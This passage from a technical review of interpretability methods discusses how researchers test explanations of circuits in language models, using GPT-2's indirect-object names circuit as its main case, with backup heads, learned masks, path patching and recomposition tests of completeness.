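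The paper proposes that scientists assign functions within a stated context, then find out which changes of context make a difference. For example, the description "MT represents depth" holds for both still and moving objects. The paper acknowledges that such descriptions may need revision as scientists try new contexts. This is a weakness, because a description that needs a new clause for every experiment wouldn't predict much.

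Attention heads can have several uses too. Induction heads are known for continuing repeated sequences. After "A B … A", they attend to the earlier B and make another B more likely. Wang and colleagues found two induction heads in the names circuit, but later heads in that circuit use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". Someone who had studied induction heads only on repeated sequences would probably not have predicted this use. Similarly, Rushing and Nanda found that the neurons involved in repair varied from prompt to prompt.

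The context includes the state of the other parts as well as the prompt. The head that copied "John" while the name movers were present helped to produce "Mary" once they were removed. A careful description of that head would therefore specify the task and which other heads were working.

Averaging can hide this kind of variation. If a connection raises the right answer's score by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero. One team in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe dropped connections whose effects had an unstable sign. Doing so could remove connections that matter in particular contexts, along with those that are only noise. Grouping the prompts by context before averaging would help distinguish the two.

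### Testing groups, masks and paths

Experimenters can find redundant parts by removing them in groups. Wang and colleagues sorted their 26 heads into seven classes, which reduces the number of pairs to test from 325 to 21. But the experimenter has to know which parts belong together before testing them. Searching again after each removal, as Wang and colleagues did to find the backup heads, doesn't require this knowledge. However, McGrath and colleagues warn that the later steps measure importance in a damaged network, which may work differently from the intact one.

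Learned masks can find pairs of parts that are both necessary, but they are less reliable when either part is enough. If part A and part B can each produce the correct output alone, a mask that keeps only A gives the correct output and incurs the penalty for one part. Keeping B as well would double the penalty without improving the output, so training drops B from the mask. The worst-case removals that Bushnaq and colleagues use in VPD would expose a mask that wrongly left out both parts, but not one that left out only B, because A alone would still give the correct output. Training a second mask with A removed would find B.

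A third option is to test connections instead of whole parts. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, in which the experimenter changes a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the final scores. Other heads on the way keep their normal values, so they can't compensate. This measures what the head contributes in the intact model. Wang and colleagues used it to find the name movers.

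Testing every route is impractical in all but the smallest networks. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a route can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them all, then pass through the MLP block or skip it. That makes 26 choices per layer and about 10¹⁷ routes through 12 layers, without counting the different tokens. One competition entry scored complete routes from input to output. Its circuits matched GPT-2 closely on the names task, but matched Qwen poorly on the same task and Llama poorly on arithmetic.

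Cutting one route may also fail to trigger a response that complete removal would. Gupta and colleagues blocked the output of the name-copying heads from reaching the backup heads but left its other routes intact. The backup heads' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly, whereas it rose when the name-copying heads were removed completely. The backup heads were therefore not simply responding to the loss of that direct input.

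### Running only the claimed parts

The methods above remove a few parts of a network, whereas a recomposition test keeps only the parts named in an explanation and replaces everything else. If those parts account for the behaviour, the reduced network should behave like the full one, including on inputs that were not used to find them.

Wang and colleagues left their 26 heads and the MLP blocks intact, and replaced the outputs of GPT-2's other heads with averages over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. GPT-2's preference for the right name stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of it. The averages contain no information about which name is right, but they still indicate, for example, that a name belongs at a certain position. The test therefore shows that the 26 heads can choose between the names, but not that they could do the whole task without the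 information in the averages.

A match like this doesn't prove that a circuit is complete either. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit that omitted the backup heads and the two heads that lower the right name's score. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit with all 26 heads, perhaps because the effects of the omissions partly canceled each other out.

They therefore added a harder test. If C is the circuit, M is the full model and F is the average preference for the right name, then for any set of heads K in the circuit,

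incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the case where either A or B is enough, a circuit containing only A matches the network perfectly. But removing A from both gives the circuit a score of 0 and leaves the network at 1, so the incompleteness is 1.

The smaller circuit matched the model poorly when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both. The full circuit matched it well in both tests, so including the backup heads had improved the account of the model. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and a search that added one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible found sets with an incompleteness, or gap between circuit and model, of up to 3.09. The model's normal preference is only 3.56, so the circuit and the model respond very differently to those removals. The worst sets usually mixed heads from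 several classes, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict a mistake. If GPT-2 chooses the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the share of prompts on which GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. They admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do on them.

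The main findings about the names circuit survive these tests, with qualifications. A separate check of the name movers' weights confirmed that they copy names: each head ranked the input name among its top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The circuit also performs well with the other heads replaced, which supports the proposed chain from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. But the model doesn't need those particular name movers, and it uses more than the circuit's 26 heads.

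Elsewhere, testing one part at a time is most likely to mislead when changing a part has no effect. For example, Wong and colleagues tried a swap at the line break after the last option, and it did nothing. The model may not use the signal there, or it may have another copy. Swapping both places together could help to distinguish these possibilities. A swap that produces the predicted answer, such as the one in a single head of Olmo, is safer evidence because it shows that the part can change the decision with everything else in place. It doesn't show how much of the decision depends on that part, or whether the part could do the same job without the rest of the network.

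Few explanations have passed a full recomposition test. The six weight components behind "her" in "The princess lost her" passed only the easier version, in which all other components are removed. The curve circuit in InceptionV1 did better because it also worked when rebuilt by hand. Nobody has yet done this for the variable that encodes which of four answers is right in a language model.
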